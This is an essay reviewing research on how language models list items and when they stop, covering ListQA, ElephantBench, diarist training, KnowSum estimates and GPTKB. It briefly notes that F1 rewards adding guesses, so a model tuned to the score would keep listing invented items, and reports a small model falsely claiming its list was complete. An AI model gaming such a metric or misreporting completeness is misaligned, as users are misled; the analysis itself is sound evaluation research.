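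The score is calculated correctly, but the question is ambiguous because two films of that name have won Academy Awards, one from 1930 and one from 2022. The key covers only the 2022 film. The 1930 film won Best Director and the award now called Best Picture, so two of the three awards marked false in the model's list are real. If the key covered both films, the list would include all six correct awards and have an F1 of 0.92. A much smaller Qwen model named three awards for the 1930 film, two of them correctly, and scored zero.

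Matching itself seems to cause few errors. Human graders checked 3,313 listed items from three models and agreed with the judge on 92.8% of them. The program had paired 99.7% of the items correctly.

Another way to test a scoring system is to have it score the reference facts themselves. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of what 20 models state when asked openly about a subject, submitted 45,312 reference facts as if a model had written them. The scoring system accepted only 64.1%, so it would have marked more than a third of a flawless answer wrong. It accepted 91.2% of the facts from Wikipedia but 56.2% of those from other web pages, partly because it didn't always retrieve the passage that supported a fact. Few list benchmarks report this check, though it takes almost no extra work.

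### How well models recall short lists

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 on *ListQA*, 36.5%, among models answering without extended reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering). The table gives results for some of the 34 models, with a dash where the team reports no figure.

| Model | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning | F1 with the source page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 60.7% | – |
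| GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 37.9% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.7% | 38.3% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 36.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 18.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3% | – | 37.6% |

Reasoning helped every model that the team tested both with and without it, by between 2.7 and 9.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than any of these, but it can't run without reasoning, so the tests can't show how much of its lead comes from reasoning. Probably most of the lead doesn't, since the model ran on its low reasoning setting and still beat Gemini 3 Flash on high (56.4%). The team ran its reasoning tests in April 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

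In the last column, Claude Opus 4.6 also received the Wikipedia page behind the question, and scores rose by 34 to 65 points. The model can evidently understand the questions and write a list in the right format, so in the closed-book test it mostly lacks access to the facts. The experiment can't distinguish facts the model never learned from those it learned but failed to recall, so it can't identify early stopping.

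The gain probably also overstates how much knowledge the models lacked. The page contains the table that the annotator used, so it shows which items count and which figures to copy. To answer a question about Californian stadiums, for example, a model must give the year, city, capacity, type and home teams of each one, and it can copy all five from the page.

About 40% of the questions ask for extra details like these, and an item with one wrong detail counts as wrong. In an example from the judge's instructions, about Tom Brady's teams, an answer that names the New England Patriots but gives the wrong starting year gets no credit. The questions without extra details are therefore a better guide to whether a list is complete. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on those and 24.9% on the detailed ones.

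Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39.2% of the questions, so its average on the rest was about 57%. When it scored zero, it usually had no correct answers to add to, so knowing when to stop hardly mattered.

### Short lists and wrong lists

The F1 of 36.5% on *ListQA* is mostly due to models listing wrong items rather than stopping too soon. In one sample, human graders put GPT-5.4's precision at 35% and its recall at 37%, and Claude Opus 4.7's at 38% for both, so most of the items these models listed were false. Their lists were about the right length, since GPT-5.4 listed an average of 5.4 items per question in that sample and Opus 4.7 listed 5.0, while the average answer key in the full set has 4.7.

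The length of the answers may be due to the prompt, which states that every answer has between three and ten items. That range gives the model a hint about when to stop, which a test of stopping needs it to judge without help. If the model can recall only two items, the prompt implies that at least one is missing, and the model may invent a third.

Some models still gave fewer than three items. GPT-5.4 mini did so on 14.0% of the questions without reasoning and on 21.7% with it. A model that believed the prompt could not have thought such a list complete. It may have run out of answers and declined to guess, although the program may also have failed to split some lists into items. *ListQA* gives no credit for declining to guess, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as eight invented names.

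In fact, guessing usually pays. Suppose a list has n items, c of them correct, and the key has t items. F1 is then 2c / (n + t). Adding one more item that has a probability p of being correct raises the expected F1 if

(c + p) / (n + t + 1) > c / (n + t), which simplifies to p > c / (n + t) = F1 / 2

So adding a guess raises F1 on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.37, any guess with a chance above about 18% helps, and a list with nothing correct gains from any guess that could be right. A model tuned to do well on this score would learn to keep listing well after its guesses become more likely wrong than right.

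In other tests the pattern is reversed, and lists are more accurate than complete. GPT-4's answers to the book questions were 51% correct but 24% complete. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on facts about human genes, including questions with several right answers, such as the proteins related to a gene. Precision was almost always higher than recall. Across models, F1 scores also correlated more strongly with recall (0.96 to 0.97) than with precision (0.69 to 0.86).

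Huang and colleagues conclude that models answer conservatively, giving the items they are surest of and leaving out others. That fits the numbers, but the questions were multiple-choice, so a model that left out a protein had seen its name among the options and not picked it, rather than failed to think of it. The result is better evidence about how readily models accept an item than about when they stop writing a list.

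The balance between omissions and false inclusions seems to depend heavily on the task, including whether the prompt gives the list's length and whether the options are visible, so neither pattern should be treated as a general fact about language models. The three tests also used different models, so their results can't be compared directly.

None of them shows that a model wrongly believed its list was complete. The prompt for the book questions forbade any comment after the list, and the *ListQA* prompt told models not to add anything the question hadn't asked for, so a model that knew its list was incomplete had no good way to report it. The answer keys are also short. When the longest answer has eight items, a model seldom has to decide whether to continue after thirty correct ones. The *ListQA* team excluded longer lists to avoid testing exhaustive enumeration.

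### Two accounts of one fact

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used even shorter lists in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Their test, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, each with two documented answers. For example, one question is about Mother Teresa's reported birth date, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The team took the disagreements from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, and kept a question only if they found independent support for both answers.

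| Model | Both accounts | Only one | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.6% | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |

Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best of the 32 models. The strongest models nearly always gave at least one documented answer but gave both only about half the time. The last column slightly overstates how often models missed both, because it also counts answers that gave a documented value alongside a contradictory wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers, though it was also one of the models tested. Human graders agreed with 90–93% of its verdicts on four of the models, and its verdicts placed it below four other models.

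How to interpret an omission here depends on the prompt. The questions don't indicate that a second answer exists, and "What birth date was reported?" rather suggests that there is only one. But the instructions with every question told the model to state all the values it recalled if it remembered that reputable sources disagreed, and to give only one if that was all it knew. The model could therefore give two answers, but it wasn't told that there were two.

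This makes the omissions more informative than those in the other tests. A model that follows these instructions and gives one date is implicitly making the "These are all I know" claim. But a model that ignored the instructions would give the same answer, so the implicit claim is weaker evidence than an explicit one.

Some of these single answers are also reasonable. One question asks how many votes in favour were reported at the first reading of New Zealand's same-sex marriage bill. The key lists 78, from a blog post, and 80, from a news site. The official count was 80. A model that gives only 80 is scored as incomplete, even if it could also have given 78 and there was good reason to leave that out. Another key lists both an active and a suspended prison sentence for the designers Dolce and Gabbana, who received a suspended one. None of the 32 models gave both accounts for either question,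 and I would not want a model to be trained to do so.

Many other omissions look like failures of recall. Models gave both accounts more often when more web pages supported the less common one. Turning reasoning on also raised the share of questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave both accounts by 14 points. The weights were the same and the model had no search tool, so without reasoning it had left out an account it was able to produce on at least 14% of the questions. Reasoning had a smaller effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash on *ListQA*, raising the share of key items that appeared anywhere in its answers from 37.8% to 43.0%.

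Taking the best answer to each question from any of the 32 models raises the share with both accounts further, to 81.2%. That figure measures the models' combined coverage, and doesn't show that any one of them had learned the account it left out.

Reasoning can also make an answer less complete. Pan and colleagues describe a question about the date of Marilyn Monroe's death. The answer key lists both 4 and 5 August 1962. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, gave both dates. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August and explicitly claimed that its answer was complete. It said that "no reputable sources report a conflicting calendar date", which contradicted its earlier answer.

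## Checking a list against what the model itself knows

If a model knows only five Zola novels and lists all five, it has stopped in the right place, even though the answer key has fifteen more. To judge whether a model stopped when it should have, we therefore need to find out which answers it knows.

For many topics, the answer key has no natural end. *Beyond Questions* collected up to 20 web pages about each of its subjects. In a sample of 100 subjects, those pages held only 41% of the information found in 200 pages. Collecting more pages would therefore lower a model's recall, even though the model hadn't changed.

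Nobody can look up the set of answers a model knows. A tester can instead teach the model invented facts, or ask it the same question many times and estimate how many answers it knows but has not yet given.

### Teaching models about invented diarists

Prato and colleagues trained language models on the diaries of fictional people. A program wrote between one and eight entries for each diarist. Each entry was a separate document with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and up to eight details, such as "Time: Morning". The models could not have seen any of this before, so the team knew exactly what the models could have learned about each diarist.

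The team then trained the models further on all the entries and on requests such as "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order." For 90% of the diarists, the training data also included the correct answer to this request. The team kept back the answers for the other 10%, using half to decide when to stop training and half for the final test. For a diarist in the final test, a model had therefore read every entry separately but never seen them listed together. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes in any of them.

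The models came from three families: OPT from Meta, Pythia from EleutherAI and Flan-T5 from Google. They had between 7 million and about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. The datasets covered between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists.

Larger models generally did better, and so did models trained on more diarists. With 8,000 diarists, the larger OPT and Pythia models tended to recall the right number of entries, while the small ones recalled a seemingly random number. Flan-T5 models of every size also recalled a seemingly random number with 8,000 diarists, and the larger ones improved only with 32,000. However, the smallest OPT model peaked at 4,000 diarists and then got worse.

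The team trained each of three small models twice on 32,000 diarists, once starting from the published model and once from random weights. The table shows the share of test questions the models answered perfectly.

| Model | Starting from random weights | Starting from the published model |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 82.2% | 91.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 45.5% | 21.6% |
| Flan-T5 Small | 12.1% | 13.1% |

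The bottom row is close to what guessing the number of entries would produce. Each count from one to eight was equally common, so a model that remembered every entry perfectly but picked the number at random would be right 12.5% of the time. This fits the team's conclusion that the models mainly had trouble with how many entries to recall, rather than what the entries said.

Pythia-70M did better at learning when to stop if it hadn't first been trained on ordinary text, and the team couldn't explain why.

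For comparison, the team also merged each diarist's entries into a single document and trained the models on those documents. This made the task much easier, because a model only had to reproduce one text it had seen in full. All the models improved, and every Flan-T5 model became nearly perfect. Flan-T5 could evidently memorise and reproduce the diaries, but it had trouble combining entries from separate documents. Combining them is the more realistic task, since a model usually learns the members of a set from many different pages.

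Longer answers were no harder for the models, which did as well on diarists with eight entries as on those with one, although eight is still a short list.

In another experiment, the team gave OPT and Pythia models a question and part of an answer. If the answer began with entry 2, the models continued with entry 3. If it jumped from entry 1 to entry 3, they continued with entry 4. They seem to have chosen the next entry by following the number in the latest heading rather than by counting the entries already written. When the team put the last entry before the first, the models continued with the second and third but later skipped some entries, including the last.

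### What the diarists show about GPT-4-style models

The experiment shows that a language model can learn to end a list once it has given every answer it knows, without a separate inventory or counter. OPT-125M did this nine times out of ten, though it is tiny by today's standards. But there are several reasons why GPT-4 and its successors might not have learned to do the same.

The diary entries were numbered, so after writing entry 4, a model only has to judge whether Tom has an entry 5, based on whether its training data included a document with that heading. Most lists don't offer such a clue. A model that has named fourteen Zola novels can't check for "the fifteenth Zola novel I know", because no text in its training data has that heading.

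The models also had a lot of direct practice at stopping. With 64,000 diarists, the training data contained 57,600 worked examples of where to stop, each ending exactly where the information in the model's training data ended. Lists in ordinary training text don't do this. A list on a web page ends when its writer runs out of items or decides to stop, regardless of what a model trained on that page will retain. Even people who write example answers to train a chatbot usually can't tell which items that particular model has learned.

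This makes it harder to interpret the benefit of larger datasets. When Prato and colleagues added diarists, they increased both the amount to memorise and the practice at stopping, so the gains may come mainly from the practice.

Finally, the models were trained on the same entries repeatedly until they had memorised them. A GPT-4-style model may have seen an obscure fact only a few times in training and recall it only under some wordings, so the set of facts it knows is much less clearly defined than the contents of Tom's diary. The team also acknowledges that so much repetition makes a model overfit to the task, and they didn't check whether it could still write ordinary text. They wanted to mix the diaries into the original training of a much larger model but couldn't afford to.

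The result is therefore good evidence that models can learn this ability, but weak evidence that any commercial model has it. Testing a commercial model on real topics requires a method that works without control over the model's training.

### Estimating how many items have yet to appear

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have caught only some of them. They could easily have missed any species they caught only once, so if there are many of these, there are probably many others they haven't caught at all.

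The same reasoning applies to a model's answers. Suppose a tester asks a model 44 separate times to name a deep-sea fish and gets 24 different correct names.

| Times a fish appeared | Number of fish | Answers this accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| Three times | 4 | 12 |
| Four times | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 44 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new is the share of draws whose answer has appeared exactly once, here 12/44, or 27%. Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee that, with N independent draws, this estimate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true chance with a probability of at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, that margin is 79 percentage points with 44 draws, which is too wide to be useful, and about 5 points with 10,000 draws. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the estimate will often be closer.

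If the chance of a new fish stayed at 27%, the next 44 answers would bring 12 new ones. But the chance falls as new fish turn up, so the full estimate alternates between adding and subtracting:

12 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 new fish

The formula comes from considering a single fish that the model names λ times, on average, in 44 answers. If its appearances follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the chance that it is absent from the first 44 answers and present in the next 44 is

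e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ)λ − e^(−λ)λ²/2! + e^(−λ)λ³/3! − …

Ignoring their signs, the terms on the right are the chances that the fish appears exactly once, twice and three times in the first 44 answers. Adding the terms, with their signs, over all the fish the model might name gives n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − …, where n₁ is the number of fish seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on.

So if this model listed the 24 fish and wrote that it knew no others, the claim would probably be false. But the estimate doesn't show which fish are missing.

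### How KnowSum looks further ahead

Forty-four more answers might still leave most of the model's knowledge unseen. To predict what t times as many new answers would bring, one multiplies the terms by increasing powers of t:

t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − t⁴·n₄ + …

This formula soon breaks down because the powers of t magnify chance variation in the counts. For the next 88 answers (t = 2), it gives 24 − 24 + 32 − 32 = 0 new fish, although it gives eight for the first 44 of them. For t = 3, it gives −72.

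Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use a smoothed version of the formula in a method called KnowSum:

unseen(t) = Σ −(−t)ˢ × P(Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s) × nₛ, for s = 1 to k

P is the chance of getting at least s heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(t+1). Multiplying each term by P shrinks the later terms, which would otherwise add the most error. For the fish, with t = 2 and k = 4, the four chances are about 0.80, 0.41, 0.11 and 0.01. The estimate becomes 0.80 × 24 − 0.41 × 24 + 0.11 × 32 − 0.01 × 32, or about 12.6 new fish, which is plausible next to the earlier figure of eight.

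KnowSum has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. For theorems, the team sent each model one prompt 30,000 times and requested 20 theorems each time. For human diseases, it sent a prompt 3,000 times and requested 50.
2. Discard invalid answers. The team looked up theorems in Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and diseases in a medical catalogue, the Human Disease Ontology.
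3. Merge different names for the same item, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras". Two names counted as one theorem if they led to the same web page.
4. Count how many items appeared once, how many appeared twice, and so on.
5. Apply the smoothed formula to estimate the number of unseen items, and add the number seen.

The team set t to 100, so the theorem's estimates predict what another three million prompts would produce. It also defined the seen-knowledge ratio as the number of items seen divided by the estimated total. A ratio near 1 means the model has already produced nearly everything it ever would.

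The table gives the results for names containing the word "theorem" and for all human diseases.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 | 1,374 | 3,002 | 0.46 |
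| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 0.61 | 193 | 752 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

By this estimate, ChatGPT-4o could have named 487 more theorems after 30,000 requests for twenty theorems each. One list of twenty would therefore be very weak evidence of how many it knew.

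According to the paper's introduction, models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. The ratios here run from 0.19 to 1.00. The team also counted a wider set of mathematical results and a narrower set of diseases, which brings the number of ratios to 36. Only 14 are between 0.20 and 0.50, and 21 are higher. The paper's other experiments, which counted things like search keywords and imaginary dream jobs, mostly gave much lower ratios.

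Li and colleagues stress that unseen knowledge can change which model ranks higher. ChatGPT-3.5 produced more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total. One would expect this from the newer model, but the estimates may not be accurate enough to support a difference of only 12%.

### How far to trust the estimates

Some of the estimates contradict each other. Everything counted as a theorem was also counted as a mathematical result, so a model's estimated total for mathematical results should be at least as large as its total for theorems. Yet the estimates for Gemini 1.5 Flash are 515 theorems and 478 mathematical results, and those for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 and 203. The estimates for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases in total, so the part exceeds the whole by 35%. This happens in three of the 18 comparisons that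 the results allow.

The long extrapolation is a likely cause. To check the method, the team hid part of its data and predicted how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but for these the team extrapolated by at most three times the amount of data it used, compared with a hundred times for the published totals.

The team chose t = 100 because the estimates level off at around t = 80. The formula levels off whatever the data, so this is not evidence that the models have run out of answers. As t grows, the multiplier for each count approaches a fixed number that depends only on k. With k = 6, for example, the multipliers approach 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1. For the fish, the formula with t = 100 gives 31 unseen fish if k = 6, 13 if k = 8, and −80 if k = 10, the three values of k that the team considered. These results show that a small sample is a poor basis for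 estimates this far ahead. The team had vastly more data than 44 answers, chose k by testing it on hidden data, and found that the choice made little difference.

Errors in checking and merging can also inflate the total. If a false theorem appears once and passes the check, it counts as an item seen once, which adds nearly six nonexistent unseen theorems to the total when k = 6 and t = 100. An unusual name for a familiar theorem has the same effect if the program fails to merge it with the usual name. The check also confirms only that a theorem of that name exists. A model could pass by attaching "theorem" to the names of famous mathematicians, or by knowing a theorem's name without being able to state the theorem.

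The formula also assumes independent draws. Starting a new conversation for each request makes the replies independent, but asking GPT-4 for more in the same conversation, as Wen and colleagues did, does not, because its earlier answers can affect later ones. The twenty theorems within one reply aren't independent either, since a model usually avoids repeating itself in a list. This matters less for rare theorems, which the estimate mostly depends on, because each appears in only a handful of the 30,000 replies, and the replies are independent of one another. But one reply may contain several rare theorems, for instance if it lists results from graph theory, and this would make the estimate less precise.

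The main limitation is that the estimated total depends on the prompt. Clearer instructions, requests for more theorems at a time, and more random sampling settings all raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. KnowSum therefore estimates how many items a model would eventually produce under one prompt and one set of settings, which can be far fewer than it has learned.

This probably explains the oddest result in the table. Llama 3 3B is a very small model, yet its estimated number of theorems is 1,331, compared with 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude probably gave much the same famous theorems every time, since Llama is unlikely to know more mathematics. DeepSeek-V3, which also scored low on theorems, named only seven different dream jobs in 1,000 attempts, and the team attributed this to its more predictable output. If the tester had shown Claude the theorem names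 that Llama produced, Claude might well have recognised most of them.

Dependence on the prompt matters less for judging a completeness claim, though. If a model says it knows no more theorems, but the same prompt produces hundreds of others on later attempts, the claim was false. The estimate can reveal false claims this way, but a ratio of 1.00 doesn't prove that a claim is true.

### Asking the model how many items it knows

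In a footnote, Li and colleagues dismiss the much easier method of asking the model "How many theorems do you know?" They say models' answers are often inconsistent or exaggerated.

A model will probably answer poorly when asked how many items on a list it can name. It can learn that the United Nations has 193 member states because that fact appears often in its training text, but the text doesn't include how many of those states this particular model can name. To answer correctly, the model would have to examine its own memory or have been trained using tests of what it remembers.

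Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how well 36 models recognised 4,685 people, software projects and other subjects, and also asked models to report on their own knowledge. They concluded that these reports reflected how prominent a subject is in training text generally, rather than what the model itself knew. The study tested recognition rather than counting, but a model that judges its knowledge by a subject's general prominence is unlikely to give a reliable count of the items it knows.

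The length of a model's answers may also indicate how much it thinks it knows. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked GPT-4o-mini for every fact it knew about millions of subjects. In early trials, the number of facts models gave varied too little between subjects, when one would expect far more about Einstein than about most people. The researchers therefore added to the prompt that there might be 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones.

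The answers then clustered around the numbers in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini gave exactly 10 facts for 860,000 subjects and exactly 50 for another 66,000, and most other answers were close to one of these lengths. It's very unlikely that it knew exactly 10 or 50 facts about so many subjects. GPT-4o-mini may have had some sense of which subjects it knew more about, but the numbers in the prompt seem to have largely determined where it stopped.

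The team also repeated the request 100 times for one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. In 52 runs the model gave about 21 facts, and in 32 others it gave about 38. Some of the extra facts may have been false or reworded, but many of the shorter answers probably stopped early.

### When a search for everything a model knows comes to an end

The facts about Vannevar Bush were the starting point for GPTKB, a much larger project. The software prompts the model for every fact it can give about one subject. It picks out the names in the answer, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and puts them in a queue. It then prompts the model about each name and adds any new names to the queue. If the model can produce only a limited number of names, the queue should eventually empty.

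Hu and colleagues stopped GPTKB after ten rounds. By then it had asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million names and collected 101 million facts, at a cost of $3,500. The model gave an empty answer for about half the names. The prompt told it to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject or if the subject wasn't a proper name, so not every empty answer means the model lacked knowledge.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) made the problem smaller by restricting the search to one topic at a time. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten runs ended on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 share index. The paper also tested five other models on Babylon.

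| Model | Babylon runs that ended | Average time | Average number of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 96 hours, then stopped | 440,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 96 hours, then stopped | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 96 hours, then stopped | 5,199 |

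The runs that didn't end are extreme cases of running on. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 produced mostly false facts. Llama 4 Scout gave catalogue numbers as names and went off topic to Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken kept repeating one king's name, adding another "-mu" each time. Each of these counted as a new name and led to another question.

GPT-4.1-mini also failed to finish when the prompts were in Italian, German or French. It kept producing slight variations on names it had already given, such as "the government of Elam" and "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The list grew without any new content, much as GPT-4's did when it repeated cantaloupes.

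A run can end before the model has listed every name it can produce. Repeated Babylon runs produced similar numbers of names, but on average two runs shared only a third of their combined names. In one comparison, 1,060 names from the first run were missing from the second. Only 152 of these had a close match there under another wording, so phrasing didn't explain most of the difference. A name was usually missing because the second run never reached the subject that would have led to it.

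The software ends the run when no new names are waiting, so the model also doesn't have to recognise that it has finished. Each answer is a separate list, which may stop too early. A model that stops early every time could end a run sooner than one that lists everything it knows.

Whether a run ends also depends on details of the set-up. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) describe a newer tool that can merge different names for the same thing during a run. They ran Babylon again with Llama 3.3 70B, and it finished in both Italian and German, even with merging turned off. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished within an hour in the earlier study, was still going after six hours. With merging turned off, it had produced 7,129 names by then, and the software had asked about only 2,175 of them. With merging turned on, Google's Gemma 4 26B finished a much broader topic, Germany,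 in 6.3 days and produced 29,423 distinct people, places and other subjects.

No search of a model's general knowledge seems to have ended, and Giordano and Razniewski point out that a search could run forever if the model keeps inventing names on a single topic. The order of the search also strongly affects what it finds. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles, each starting from Vannevar Bush and following the links in its own text. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three sets of articles. The models surely share far more knowledge than that, so each search must have missed much of what its model knew.

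The largest search of a recent model has the same limitation. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, spent 70 days and $6,992 questioning GPT-5.1. They collected 38.4 million facts and 1.6 million distinct subjects, but their averages imply that they had asked about only a million of these subjects. More than half of the subjects, 885,218, had come up just once. So many single appearances suggest that GPT-5.1 could have produced many more subjects. The Good-Turing formula can't reliably estimate the total from this figure, though, because the subjects weren't independent draws.

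## Asking the model to check its own list

Few users will send a prompt 30,000 times to find out what a model left out. Most would just ask the model to check its list. This can mean asking whether a listed title is correct ("Does *Thérèse Raquin* belong to the cycle?") or whether the list is complete ("Is anything missing?").

Chen and colleagues show that finding missing titles would be harder than finding false ones even for an ideal checker. Suppose a checker could determine without error whether any given title belongs to Zola's Rougon-Macquart cycle. It could find every false inclusion in a list of twelve by checking each title. But those twelve checks would give the same results whether the cycle had ten other novels or none, so the checker would have to generate the title *La Terre* before it could discover that the novel was missing.

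This argument applies to people as well as models. It shows that a checker can't rule out omissions this way, though it may still find some. Measuring how often models find them requires experiments.

### Picking out words from the prompt

Chen and colleagues put every possible answer in the prompt to test listing separately from remembering. Each of their 240 questions gave the model 15 English words and a rule, such as "ends with the letter 's'" or "has 8 or more letters". In one version, the model had to list all the words that fitted the rule. In another, it answered yes or no about each word separately. A program worked out the correct answers, so the answer key was complete.

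The table shows F1 for both versions, and for a third in which the model wrote the rule as a short computer program. A dash means the team reports no figure.

| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | – |
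| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 | – |

Larger Qwen models were better at both tasks, but every size was worse at listing than at judging. The same gap appeared with whole numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime", so it isn't limited to spelling rules, which are harder for language models because they process tokens rather than letters. The Qwen models scored between 0.94 and 1.00 when judging the numbers and between 0.66 and 0.79 when listing them.

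The models can't have failed to recall the words, because all 15 were in the prompt. They could also express the rule almost perfectly. When the team ran the programs the models had written, F1 was 0.98 or higher, even for the smallest model. However, the prompt had already stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code. This method could help someone who wants the African countries whose names start with "M", since a program can filter a full list of countries, but it wouldn't help someone who wants the titles of Zola's novels, because no rule generates them.

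Stopping too soon explains little of the gap. The team also had models mark every word true or false on a form, so the models didn't have to decide when to stop. This raised Qwen 14B's F1 from 0.40 to 0.53 in a rerun, still well below the 0.76 it scored on separate questions. In another test, the 7B model's lists were long enough, averaging 5.5 words when the correct lists averaged 4.9, but many of the words were wrong and its F1 was only 0.42.

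The team also tested whether chat training had taught the models to give short answers. A version of the 7B model without that training listed 8.5 words on average and scored no better than the chat version given the same prompt (0.38 for both), so chat training doesn't seem to be the cause.

Going through the words one at a time helped much more. When Qwen 72B labelled all 15 words yes or no in a single answer, its F1 was 0.71, about the same as the 0.72 it scored when it answered separate questions. Smaller models gained less.

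Extended reasoning may work in the same way. With reasoning turned on, the gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and from 0.08 to 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model apply the rule to each word before it writes the list. That requires a rule to apply, and in this experiment the model was also given all the candidates. When the task was writing tests for computer code, reasoning helped Opus but not GPT-5.1.

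### Listing synonyms from memory

For a second set of questions, Chen and colleagues put no candidates in the prompt. They asked for every English word with a given meaning and compared the answers with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", WordNet lists "archetype", "original" and "pilot". Qwen 14B gave the first two, missed "pilot", and added others, including "master" and "prototype".

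"Master" seems a good answer, but it counted as false because WordNet doesn't list it under this meaning. The team therefore relies on recall rather than precision. Recall rose from 23% for the smallest Qwen model to 58% for the largest, so even the largest left out about two-fifths of WordNet's words.

The team then tried to make each model repair its own lists. It asked for the synonyms ten times with more randomness, pooled the answers, and had the same model judge every word in the pool. (The paper labels these results as coming from the visible word lists, but the starting scores match the synonym task.)

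| Model | F1 of a single list | Recall of the pool | Precision of the pool | F1 after self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.17 | 43% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.23 | 55% | 10% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.19 | 52% | 6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.17 | 49% | 5% | 0.14 |

Only the 14B model improved with self-checking, and only slightly. One reason is that even ten attempts produced at most 55% of the correct words, and self-checking can't add words the model never produced.

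The other reason is the number of wrong words. Chen and colleagues write that the models filtered their own suggestions barely better than chance, but the published figures suggest that some did better. By a rough calculation from the averages, the 14B model kept about three-quarters of the right words and rejected about three-quarters of the wrong ones. But its pool had about 17 wrong words for every right one, so five wrong words for every right one remained after filtering.

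This helps to explain why the same kind of check looked more useful for GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's late answers were correct, so removing the ones it rejected left a list with fairly few errors. Self-evaluation can therefore improve the precision of a decent list, but it does much less for a large pool of guesses. Judging the listed items does not add missing ones in either case.

### Finding planted errors

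Chen and colleagues tested whether models could check a finished list of synonyms by asking them what to remove and what to add. Some lists matched WordNet exactly, some included two words that didn't belong, and some were missing two synonyms.

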